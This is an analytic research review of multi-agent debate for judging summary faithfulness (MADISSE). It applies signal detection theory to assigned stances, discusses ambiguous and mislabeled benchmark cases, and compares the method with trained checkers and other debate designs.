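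If errors were rarer, assigning stances would add more false alarms for each extra error caught. At the same rates, in 10,000 summaries of which 100 were unfaithful, assigning stances would catch about 23 more errors and add about 375 false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least 16 times as bad as checking a sound summary. On CNN itself, missing an error would have to be only about 1.5 times as bad.

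The paper offers two explanations for the false alarms. The first is that stances make agents more sensitive to possible errors, so they object for superficial reasons such as missing context or omitted details. Agent 4's complaint about the missing cost in the library example is one such objection. Koupaee and colleagues suggest refining the guidelines, but the guidelines already state that leaving out even crucial details doesn't make a summary unfaithful. An agent trying to support the line "The summary is unfaithful" may use any objection it can find, so another rule might not change much.

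Their second explanation is that some summaries are ambiguous, so a debater can reasonably reject one that an annotator accepted. Removing such summaries lowered the false positive rate.

Superficial objections could also inflate the number of errors caught. MADISSE counts an unfaithful summary as caught if the final verdict is "unfaithful", whatever reason the agents give. If Agent 4's complaint had won the debate, the library summary would have counted as caught even though no agent had noticed the invented storm. *C2-Faith* (2026) measured the difference between detecting an error and locating it for models that check step-by-step reasoning. The models recognized that a flawed chain contained an error in 88% to 94% of cases, but identified the exact step 26 to 33 percentage points less often. A similar check of MADISSE's explanations would show how many of the 64 errors on MediaSum the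 agents found.

### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

An evaluator may catch more errors either because it has become better at telling unfaithful summaries from faithful ones or because it now flags summaries on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two changes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of jury instructions. Changing the definition of reasonable doubt makes jurors more or less willing to convict, but not better at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent.

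The theory treats each decision as if the evaluator gave the summary a suspicion score and raised an alarm whenever the score exceeded a threshold. Scores for unfaithful summaries are higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure of discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, negative for smaller shares and positive for larger ones. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator can't tell the groups apart. The position of the threshold is

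c = −[z(share of errors caught) + z(share of false alarms)] / 2

A value of 0 means no leaning either way, and a positive value means that the evaluator is reluctant to raise an alarm.

Koupaee and colleagues don't report these measures, but they can be calculated from the paper's error rates. On MediaSum without stances, 32 of 116 errors were detected (27.6%) and 2 of 150 cases were false alarms (1.3%), so d′ is −0.60 − (−2.22), or about 1.6. With balanced stances in three sessions, the rates are 55.2% and 14.0%, so d′ is 0.13 − (−1.08), or about 1.2, and the threshold falls from 1.4 to 0.5. With an "unfaithful" majority, d′ is 1.1 and the threshold is 0.2.

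By this calculation, the stances made the evaluator much more likely to flag errors but no better at distinguishing summaries with errors from those without. Balanced accuracy still rose because the starting threshold was so high. With d′ fixed at 1.2, lowering the threshold from 1.4 to 0.5 would raise balanced accuracy from about 59% to 71%, a larger gain than the stances produced on MediaSum.

The table gives d′ for all four collections.

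| | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without stances | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Debate with stances, one session | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Three sessions, debate vote | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On CNN, d′ stays near 1.5 throughout. On none of the four collections is it clearly higher with stances than without.

### How far to trust the calculation

The fall in d′ on MediaSum is uncertain because the stance-free figure is based on only two false alarms. With five instead of two, d′ would have been about 1.2, the same as with stances. If the two results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference of 0.4 is about ±0.7.

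The formula also assumes that suspicion scores follow a normal curve and are equally spread out for faithful and unfaithful summaries. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, yes-or-no verdicts can't test either assumption, and equal spread is often doubtful. It could easily fail here, since some unfaithful summaries contain glaring errors and others a single wrong word. If scores for unfaithful summaries were about 1.6 times as spread out as those for faithful ones, both MediaSum results would fit an evaluator with unchanged discrimination and a lower threshold. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that stances harm discrimination, but it gives no sign that they improve it.

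A lower threshold can still be useful, and the additional flags are far from random. If more summaries were flagged at random, on top of those flagged by the debate without stances, until there were 21 false alarms, this would catch about 11 more errors, for a total of 43, whereas balanced stances caught 64. The debate with balanced stances must therefore have used information about the summaries that was not reflected in the stance-free verdicts. Moving from balanced stances to an "unfaithful" majority catches nine more errors, compared with the five or six that random flagging would add, so balanced stances already seem to capture most of the useful information.

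The pattern across collections also fits a lower threshold for flagging errors. Lowering the threshold should help least where the model already flags summaries readily. Llama 3 70B did this most on XSum, where by itself it flagged 16.5% of the faithful summaries. Three sessions also gained least over the single model on XSum, at 6.6 points compared with 14.4 on MediaSum. XSum is also the collection where GPT-4o-mini's best debate failed to beat self-consistency.

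### What parallel sessions add

The best evidence of better discrimination comes from the parallel sessions. On MeetingBank, one session with stances caught 72 errors and raised 42 false alarms, while three sessions with a debate vote caught 66 errors and raised 21 false alarms. d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.6, and changing the threshold alone would not usually produce such a rise.

One likely reason is that a far-fetched objection can win one session and still lose the vote. The smaller Llama model also benefited on MediaSum, where d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.9.

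This improvement is relative to a single session with stances. On MeetingBank, d′ only returned to the level of a single session without stances. Three sessions without stances might have done better, but Koupaee and colleagues didn't test them. The combination is still practical, because the stances lower the threshold and the vote removes some of the weak objections that result.

### The missing control

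None of these experiments compares the debate with a single model told to assume that the summary contains an error and look for it, which would take one call. The baselines receive a neutral request to check the summary and don't get the debaters' 13 guidelines. The stance-free debate includes the guidelines and still raised only two false alarms on MediaSum, so the guidelines alone probably don't explain the change.

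Changing a judge's prompt can move its threshold for flagging errors without making it better at detecting them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ask whether each remedy for a judge "slides the point along a curve or lifts the curve", that is, whether it only moves the threshold or improves detection. In one test, they had a model look for errors in 300 clinical texts labeled by physicians. Asking it to check for completeness as well as accuracy raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, and the share of sound texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the threshold was set so that each prompt flagged 10% of the sound texts, both prompts caught the same share of errors. Without that adjustment, the new prompt lowered balanced accuracy by about 5.5 points, because the model already flagged too many sound texts. A similar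 shift can therefore look like an improvement or a decline, depending on the evaluator's initial threshold.

Dividing work among agents can have a similar effect without any debate. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) had models check 300 synthetic credit memos against six requirements, either in one call or with three agents checking two requirements each. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the three agents caught 87.7% of the defects, compared with 82.5% for the single call, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.3% to 2.5%. On the three models where Liu could calculate d′, it didn't change significantly, but the threshold for reporting a defect fell on all three.

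Liu also included a version of the control that MADISSE lacks, in which a single agent checked each memo three times and a requirement counted as violated if any check flagged it. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 95.0% with Haiku, compared with 92.6% for the team, and it did no worse than the team on any of the four models. The team's agents didn't debate or argue for assigned stances, so the result doesn't apply directly to MADISSE, but it does show that repeated calls to one agent, with a lower threshold for flagging violations, can do at least as well as a team.

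Ji reports a comparable shift in a panel that does debate. On a set of machine-written answers, the panel's rejection rate for unsupported claims was 10.7 percentage points higher than a single model's, and its acceptance rate for supported claims was 6.7 points lower. The panel used a different, larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, and Ji calls for a control that uses the same model.

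The fairest comparison would set the evaluators to the same false positive rate and count the errors each catches. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues generally that comparing two judges at their default thresholds means comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. It recommends asking a judge for scores and applying different cutoffs. For MADISSE on MediaSum, the test would be to set a single model's threshold to allow 21 false alarms and see whether it catches more or fewer than 64 errors.

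The 40 GPT-4o-mini answers per summary would already be enough for most of this test. Self-consistency flags a summary only if a majority of the answers are "unfaithful", so a cautious model still flags few summaries. Flagging a summary when just 10 or 5 of the 40 answers are "unfaithful" would lower the threshold without any debate. If the debate still caught more errors with the same number of false alarms, that would be good evidence that the agents' arguments improve detection.

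## Summaries that are neither clearly faithful nor unfaithful

MADISSE's accuracy figures depend on labels that mark every summary as either faithful or unfaithful. Koupaee and colleagues found that some summaries fit neither label well, and added a third, "ambiguous". A summary is ambiguous if, given the document, it can reasonably be read in more than one way and those readings lead to opposite verdicts.

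### Two readings and two verdicts

Suppose an article reports that Angela Merkel announced on Monday that she would meet the French president on Thursday. The summary reads, "Merkel announced a meeting with the French president on Monday." In that sentence, "on Monday" could refer to either the announcement or the meeting.

- Merkel announced [a meeting with the French president] [on Monday]. The announcement came on Monday, so the summary is faithful.
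- Merkel announced [a meeting with the French president on Monday]. The meeting falls on Monday, so the summary is unfaithful.

Ambiguity in this sense depends on the document as well as the sentence. If the article put both the announcement and the meeting on Monday, the sentence would still have two parses, but both would be faithful, so no third label would be needed. A summary also isn't ambiguous just because it is hard to check. If the only relevant line is buried in a long transcript, annotators may disagree only until one of them finds it.

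The taxonomy has three main groups, which the earlier library article can illustrate. The article reported that the library would close on March 3 for about six months.

- **Implicit reasoning.** The verdict depends on an inference that the document doesn't spell out. A summary might say that the library will reopen in September, which follows from the dates only if the work stays on schedule.
- **Meaning.** A word or phrase has more than one sense. A summary might say that the library will be closed all summer. This is right if summer ends with August and probably wrong if it ends at the equinox.
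- **Context.** The verdict depends on surrounding information that the summary leaves out. If the council approved the new roof on condition that the state pays half, some readers will accept "the council approved the new roof" as a fair shortening and others will find it misleading.

### How well annotators agree on the third label

Annotators applied the taxonomy to 770 summary sentences from MeetingBank and marked 131 (17%) as ambiguous. Agreement between annotators was about 0.40 before experts settled the disputes and 0.73 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

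The first figure is low for a label that is supposed to deal with disagreement. With a middle category, annotators have to distinguish ambiguous sentences from both faithful and unfaithful ones, which gives them two distinctions to disagree about instead of one. They also have to decide which readings are sound, and people differ in how far-fetched a reading they will accept. The second figure describes the labels after experts had worked through the disputes, so it doesn't show that a new group of annotators would pick the same 131 sentences.

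It would be wrong to conclude from this that the category is empty.

 

Annotators can disagree about where ambiguity begins and still agree about which sentences are clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful. But the low agreement on ambiguity limits how precisely anyone can measure the accuracy of an ambiguity detector, because other annotators would have labeled some of its apparent mistakes differently.

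### Detecting ambiguity

Koupaee and colleagues compared four ways to detect ambiguous cases. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The last column of the table shows how many of each method's flags would be correct on the 770 MeetingBank sentences if the method erred equally often on ambiguous and clear sentences.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
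| Repeated sampling of a model's verdict | 52.0% | 18% |
| A model with the taxonomy alone | 59.3% | 23% |
| Agents that never leave their assigned stance | 66.1% | 29% |
| A model that reads the debate's arguments | 71.4% | 34% |

Under this assumption, the best method would find about 94 of the 131 ambiguous sentences but wrongly flag about 183 clear ones. About two-thirds of its flags would be wrong because clear sentences outnumber ambiguous ones by almost five to one. The method could be good enough to choose sentences for a person to check, but not to label them automatically.

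Repeated sampling detects ambiguous sentences hardly better than guessing does. A model may interpret the Merkel sentence the same way every time, which makes its verdicts look certain. Its verdicts may also vary on a clear sentence because the document is long. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on summaries of short stories. With three verdicts sampled per claim, balanced accuracy at detecting subjective claims was 50.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57.7% for GPT-4.

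Assigned stances help with this problem because they give some agents a reason to look for the less obvious reading. An agent assigned the stance "The summary is unfaithful" may notice that "on Monday" could refer to the meeting, even if the model would normally read the sentence the other way.

### What a lasting disagreement can mean

If both readings of a summary are sound, neither side has an argument that should make the other give way, so a two-to-two split can be the right result. If pressure to agree makes the two agents defending one reading concede, the verdict becomes unanimous, and a user who sees only the verdict can't distinguish the ambiguous summary from one with an obvious error.

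A model that reads the debate transcript does better than a rule based on the agents' positions, perhaps because the transcript preserves their arguments. The model can recognize a good case for each side even if one side later gave in, and it can dismiss a poor case even if an agent never dropped it.

Agents can also keep disagreeing because they are stubborn. If a second agent had backed Agent 3's claim about storm damage until the end, the library debate would have looked as evenly divided as a debate about the Merkel sentence.

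Asking each side to state how it interprets the summary could distinguish ambiguous wording from disagreement over the evidence. In the Merkel debate, the sides would attach "on Monday" to different events. In the library debate, they would interpret "storm-damaged" the same way and differ only over the evidence. This test wouldn't settle cases of implicit reasoning, where both sides can interpret a sentence the same way and still disagree about how much a reader may infer from it.

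### Removing the disputed cases

Koupaee and colleagues report that their approach performs even better when ambiguous summaries are removed. Almost any evaluator would probably improve, because ambiguous summaries are harder to judge and their labels are less reliable. Showing that ambiguity itself matters would require a comparison with the effect of removing an equal number of difficult but unambiguous summaries.

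Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, show that cleaning benchmark data can have a large effect. They had four models judge 1,749 statements from 14 benchmarks for checking claims against documents. Two people then reviewed the 344 statements where a model contradicted the human label and three further checks approved its reasoning. They found 159 ambiguous, 117 mislabeled and 68 on which the model was wrong.

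The researchers then removed the ambiguous statements and corrected the wrong labels. They measured accuracy with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false flags for both labels. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, rose from 73.4 to 81.2 but fell from second to fifth among the nine evaluators. How a benchmark handles disputed cases could therefore affect which evaluator someone chooses.

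On the ambiguous statements alone, o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. A coin toss would score roughly 50, so o1 contradicted the labels almost every time. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow slightly different conventions for such cases. The selection procedure is probably a larger cause of the low scores, because the set contains only statements on which at least one strong model had already contradicted the label, and o1 is likely to agree with other strong models. For the same reason, part of the rise after cleaning comes from removing or relabeling cases where strong models had been marked wrong.

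Comparing the models' verdicts with each other gives better evidence of ambiguity than comparing them with the original labels. The two top models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear statements and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. We would expect lower agreement if the ambiguous statements allow more than one verdict, but it could also occur if they are harder to judge.

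Some of these statements came from three of the datasets used to test MADISSE. Of the 100 statements sampled from MeetingBank, 11 were ambiguous, as were 13 of the 100 from MediaSum. Seo and colleagues caution against applying their rates to whole datasets, because they had already filtered out many vague statements and balanced the labels. Most of the corrections changed a label from "unfaithful" to "faithful". In the CNN sample, the number of statements labeled unfaithful fell from 47 to 21. Some of the errors that evaluators seem to miss may therefore be mistakes in the original labels.

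### Labels that are simply wrong

Other labels are wrong in the opposite direction. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators apply that rule. They had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then combined the scores by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, so one unsupported sentence gives the summary a 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence gets 0.67.

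Human labels correlated more closely with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Annotators seem to pass some summaries that are mostly right. The minimum is also more sensitive to a model's own mistakes, so the researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models accurate enough for the comparison to hold.

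The researchers also looked for summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the CNN summaries labeled faithful and 40% of those from a mixed group of other sources. A manual review of up to 25 such summaries per benchmark found that 10 of 13 flagged sentences from CNN and 22 of 28 from the mixed group were unfaithful. An additional test on TofuEval, a benchmark built on dialogues from MeetingBank and MediaSum, found that annotators had also accepted some individual sentences that contained an unsupported detail.

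Some of MADISSE's false alarms may therefore be correct. If annotators missed an error in 2% of the 501 CNN summaries labeled faithful, about ten summaries are mislabeled, compared with 23 false alarms in a single session with stances. A disputed label also isn't enough to show that a summary is ambiguous. If an annotator overlooked an invented detail, rereading the document settles the question, and calling the summary ambiguous would hide the mistake.

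### One gray zone or several

Benchmarks differ in how they define the cases between faithful and unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024) labels content "questionable" if people may classify it differently, and "benign" if it goes beyond the passage but readers welcome it because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, consider these definitions too subjective and replace them with two others.

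- A sentence is out-dependent if the document alone doesn't imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do.
- A sentence is ambiguous if it has several interpretations that would get different labels.

Their example of the first category comes from an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth "green jacket". The summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know golf will find this fully supported, but others can't derive it from the article. The second category includes a sentence about a factory "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the verdict depends on what "in 2007" modifies, just as the verdict on the Merkel sentence depends on what "on Monday" modifies.

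Of the 2,044 sentences in Ding and colleagues' study, about 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues report a much higher ambiguous share for MeetingBank, 17%, but they include implicit reasoning, whereas Ding and colleagues count a sentence as faithful if the document implies it without stating it. Another 13% of Ding and colleagues' sentences were of this kind. The texts also differ, since speakers in meetings often leave part of their meaning unstated.

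Judging whether a summary is faithful takes judgment even when the definitions are strict. In one article, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changes to "Syrian airspace". The annotators for *FaithBench* all called this an unwanted error. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" could refer to Syria. The grammar may allow that reading, but Turkey would be unlikely to warn a jet to leave another country's airspace, so the earlier *FaithBench* label seems better.

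Models rarely identify either kind of borderline sentence. They mostly labeled out-dependent sentences faithful, perhaps because they implicitly supplied the missing knowledge. Giving GPT-5 the relevant web pages made its out-dependent labels more accurate but didn't help it find more out-dependent sentences.

Another option is to change the summary. Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite unclear claims about stories, for example by replacing "aliens" with the story's own phrase, "strange figures". All three annotators agreed on 36% of the original claims and 57% of the rewritten ones. The rewrites also corrected plain errors, so the gain isn't due to clarity alone. Annotators disagreed about as often on summaries written by people as on those written by models (they fully agreed on 76% and 73% of claims), so ambiguity isn't limited to machine-written text.

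This work supports marking disputed cases separately, but it gives less support to a single third label. A missing piece of golf knowledge calls for a reference, a misplaced date for a rewrite, and a bold inference for a decision about how much inference to allow. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting invented content, notes that binary labels merge different kinds of failure. One broad "ambiguous" label could do the same. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, propose explaining the ambiguity instead of predicting a label on which people disagree. A debate with assigned stances suits this approach because its transcript already contains an argument for each reading.

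## How other evaluators compare

Every baseline in the MADISSE experiments so far uses the same general-purpose model as the debate. Researchers can also train a small model only to check claims against documents, which it does in one pass.

### A small trained checker

The best-known checker of this kind is MiniCheck, which Tang and colleagues trained on synthetic examples and released in 2024. Koupaee and colleagues include it in their full results. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, in percent. The debates used Llama 3 70B.

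| Evaluator | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 68.1 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Debate with stances, one session | 75.1 | 68.1 | 66.9 | 75.1 |
| Three sessions, debate vote | 77.4 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 |

MiniCheck beats a single debate session on MediaSum and CNN, though by less than the margin of error. It may also beat a single session on XSum, because the published error rates imply that the session scored below 75.1%. Three sessions score about the same as MiniCheck on three of the collections and nine points higher on MeetingBank. They average about 2.5 points higher than MiniCheck but require at least 12 calls to a much larger model.

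Six of the seven older trained checkers in the same comparison scored between 50.8% and 54.6% on CNN, barely better than guessing.

MiniCheck does better on single sentences than on whole summaries. On MeetingBank it scored 77.3% sentence by sentence, close to the 79.7% of a debate session, but nine points lower on whole summaries. False alarms may explain part of the drop, because one wrongly flagged sentence is enough to get a whole summary flagged. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences, independently of one another, would flag 27% (1 − 0.9³) of sound three-sentence summaries.

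### Newer models without a debate

MiniCheck remained competitive in 2025. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that a version with seven billion parameters averaged 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a larger benchmark that includes all four of these collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 77.2% and GPT-4o 75.9%. *PrefixNLI* (November 2025) still called this version of MiniCheck the state of the art.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same benchmark with cleaned labels. The models judged individual claims, so the scores below aren't directly comparable with MADISSE's.

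| Model | MeetingBank | MediaSum | CNN | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 71.5 | 62.3 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 67.8 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 82.9 | 65.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 91.4 | 83.5 | 86.8 | 76.8 |

Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning mode raised its scores by 8.5 to 18 points, a larger gain than Llama 3 70B got from assigned stances or from being asked to reason step by step. A model that has learned to reason at length may therefore find many of the errors that stances were meant to expose. Some of DeepSeek's advantage could come from how the labels were cleaned, if strong reasoning models helped decide which ones were wrong, as they did in Seo and colleagues' work.

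Si and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter checker, and report that it beats o3 and GPT-5.2 on average over 12 tasks. Unlike MiniCheck, it explains its verdicts, which had been one of the main attractions of a debate. They generated the training explanations with DeepSeek and discarded those that came with a wrong verdict or didn't make the right label more likely for the model they were training. They then rewarded the checker for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained Llama 3.1 8B to the right verdict. An explanation could earn the second reward by simply stating the answer, so a high reward is weak evidence that the checker has found the actual error.

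Finding the exact error is still hard for some newer models. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tests hallucination detection in general, not only in summaries. On one of its English tests, GPT-5.4 judged 71.3% of cases correctly but scored 42.9 out of 100 for marking the passage that contained the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 84.9% correctly and scored 73.0 for marking the passage.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of MADISSE's stance assignment with models like these. It would help less with models that already catch most errors, though it could still help with ambiguous summaries.

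### Justifying every answer

Several other designs handle stances differently. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate and warn that comparisons between papers are unreliable when researchers don't state those decisions. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that change one part of a design and keep the rest the same.

Fang and colleagues, who make agents justify an imposed answer against a critic, began with the problem of shared mistakes. When three GPT-3.5 agents debated in the ordinary way, more than half of the group's errors came on questions where all three had started with the same wrong answer. Sampling more answers didn't solve this. With seven independent answers per question, about 40% of the errors came on questions where six of them gave the same wrong answer.

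Giving every possible answer an advocate puts the right answer into such a debate. On HoVer, a set of claims that a model must check by combining several pieces of evidence, the method scored 67.6 on three-step claims and 63.6 on four-step claims, compared with 64.8 and 60.7 for ordinary debate. On CommonsenseQA, it got 79.3% right, six more questions out of 300 than self-consistency, a vote among seven answers, which got 77.3%. The method used 2,468 tokens per question there, more than three times as many as self-consistency.

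Fang and colleagues then replaced the exchange with the critic and kept the justifications. The table gives macro F1 for HoVer and accuracy for the other two tests, in percent.

| What the judge reads | HoVer, three steps | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifications and exchanges with critics | 68.2 | 82.7 | 79.3 |
| Justifications only | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Justifications and each agent's review of its own | 60.6 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
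| Justifications and an ordinary debate | 62.2 | 67.7 | 72.0 |

A single GPT-3.5 model reasoning step by step scored 78.3% on CosmosQA and 74.7% on CommonsenseQA. So a judge that read an uncriticized argument for every answer did about as well as a model that answered alone. Assigning stances to models produces arguments for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, and the judge seems to need criticism of those arguments.

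When the "true" and "false" agents on HoVer still disagreed after one exchange, the judge picked the right side about twice as often as the wrong one. Accuracy fell when agents debated for more rounds or when more of them defended wrong answers. Fang and colleagues suspect that agents drift from their assigned answers back to the model's own bias, and they limit the debate to one round by default. MADISSE allows three rounds but does not test whether one would be enough.

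### Judging a claim and its contradiction

*CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon system for detecting false claims, creates disagreement without telling any agent what to defend. It gives one agent the original claim and another agent a claim that contradicts it. For "chairs with cotton seats are durable", the second claim might be that such chairs wear out quickly. Each agent decides whether its own claim is true.

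If one agent accepts its claim and the other rejects its own, the two verdicts are consistent and the process can stop. If both accept or both reject, each agent reads the other's claim, verdict and reasons, then judges its own claim again, for up to two rounds. A judge decides any cases that remain unresolved.

The researchers compared this with other debates on BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions they turned into statements, and on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The scores are macro F1 in percent.

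| Method | BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | SciFact, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 80.5 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| One side told to disagree | 78.9 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| A justification for every answer | 82.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| A claim and its contradiction | 84.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.7 |

The contradiction method did best in all four columns. It also used fewer tokens than the other debates, at about 2,200 per claim on a set of Amazon product claims, compared with 3,080 for Fang and colleagues' method. On BoolQ, Qwen, the smaller model, did worse in both designs with assigned stances than in ordinary debate. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their system with a vote of independent answers that used the same number of tokens, or with a single model that judged both claims.

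Sonnet's score on BoolQ depended on how the contradiction was worded. It fell to 79.2, below ordinary debate, when the second claim was only the first with a "not" added. Freely written contradictions gave 82.5, but only 78% of them actually contradicted the original, and only 63% did when the claim contained a precise number. The full system checks each contradiction with a small entailment model and uses the plain negation if the check fails, which raised the share of valid contradictions to 95.6%. A specific counterclaim probably helps because it gives an agent something definite to look for.

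This method would need a different stopping rule for summaries. The library article never mentions a storm, so it supports neither the claim that a storm damaged the roof nor the claim that no storm did. Two agents checking these claims against the article should both reject them. The rejections show that the summary contains an unsupported detail, which is enough to judge it unfaithful. The Amazon system would treat the rejections as inconclusive and ask the agents to reconsider, although both were right.

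### Assigned sides before a judge

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) has the worst results for assigned sides. Pairs of different models looked for errors in GPT-4's responses on three tasks: writing mathematics problems to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. The judge used the same model as the first debater.

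In the first of three designs, each debater defends an assigned verdict. In the second, the debaters try to reach a consensus, as in Du and colleagues' protocol. In the third, which Chen and colleagues propose, the debaters collaborate by adding evidence the other missed and conceding good points. A program checks that their quotations are exact, and they debate only if they disagree at the start.

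The table gives the F2 score averaged over the three tasks, from ten runs. F2 is 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of flags that are right and recall *R* is the share of errors caught. It gives recall more weight than precision.

| Debaters (the first is also the judge's model) | Better model alone | Assigned sides | Consensus | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
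| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Assigned sides lost 10 to 38 points compared with the better model alone. But F2 can make a cautious judge look worse than it is. If 60% of responses contain errors, an evaluator that flags every one of them without reading it gets an F2 of 88. The F1 and F2 scores from a single run of the first pair on the mathematics task fit these counts:

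| | Errors caught, of 87 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 |
| Assigned sides | 56 | 28 |
| Consensus | 86 | 48 |
| Collaboration | 87 | 48 |

In every row, about two thirds of the flags are correct. On this task, assigning sides mainly made the judge flag fewer responses, and the collaborative debate scored highest because it flagged slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did alone.

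In MADISSE, by contrast, assigned stances increased the number of flags. Both results could arise because hearing a case for each side pulls an evaluator away from its usual verdict. Alone, Llama 3 70B passed nearly every summary, while GPT-4o-mini flagged most of these mathematics problems. But this explanation can't be complete. When GPT-4o-mini debated the stronger DeepSeek-R1 about whether questions were answerable, the judge caught only 10 of 87 errors and raised 10 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini alone caught 68 and raised 39. The judge's flags were therefore less accurate as well as fewer, with 50% correct compared with 64% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

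Chen and colleagues found that debaters with assigned sides often invented evidence or overstated their case. They explain this with a model in which the judge starts with some odds that the response contains an error, and each message changes them:

new log odds = old log odds + log (chance of the message if there is an error / chance of the message if there is none)

Suppose the judge puts the odds that a response contains an error at 3 to 1. If a debater attacks every response in the same way, the attack is equally likely whether the response is flawed or sound, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the debater can quote a damaging line from 60% of flawed responses but only 20% of sound ones, a quotation triples the odds to 9 to 1. A debater with an assigned stance can therefore still send useful messages, as long as the truth affects what it can find to say.

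The paper's theorem considers the worst case, in which both debaters send messages unrelated to the truth and an ideal judge ignores them, so competition does no better than the judge alone. The paper also ranks collaboration first, consensus second and competition last, but the experiments are better evidence than this ranking. The ranking compares the worst stable outcome of competition with the best stable outcomes of the other two, and it assumes that collaborating agents want to be informative, which prompting can encourage but not guarantee.

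Assigning sides hurts performance partly because the models debate cases that need no debate. When Chen and colleagues skipped the debate wherever the two models already agreed, the assigned-side design improved but still did worse than collaborative debate for every pair of models. Collaborative debate also beat repeated voting by the same two models, which leveled off at an F2 of about 82 after 28 calls.

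Some evidence from other tasks is consistent with this. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that collaborative debate consistently outperformed adversarial debate in its tests. Carro and colleagues found that, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate helped when the judge's initial view was right and hurt when it was wrong, and that the two effects canceled out. That would make assigned-side debate a poor way to correct a judge's mistaken initial view.

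### Strict and lenient judges

A faithfulness check has two possible verdicts, but many evaluators give a score. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested assigned attitudes on 700 summaries of news articles from the SummEval benchmark and on 600 Korean essays. People had scored each text from 1 to 5 on several criteria, which for the summaries were coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

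In the main debate, a strict and a lenient judge score the text independently, then read each other's scores and reasons and revise their own over four more rounds. The result is the average of their final scores. In a neutral debate, both judges get the same balanced instructions. The table gives results on the summaries, averaged over six models. Error is the root mean square distance from the human scores, and rank correlation shows how well an evaluator orders the summaries from worst to best.

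| Evaluator | Average score | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Single strict judge | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Single lenient judge | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
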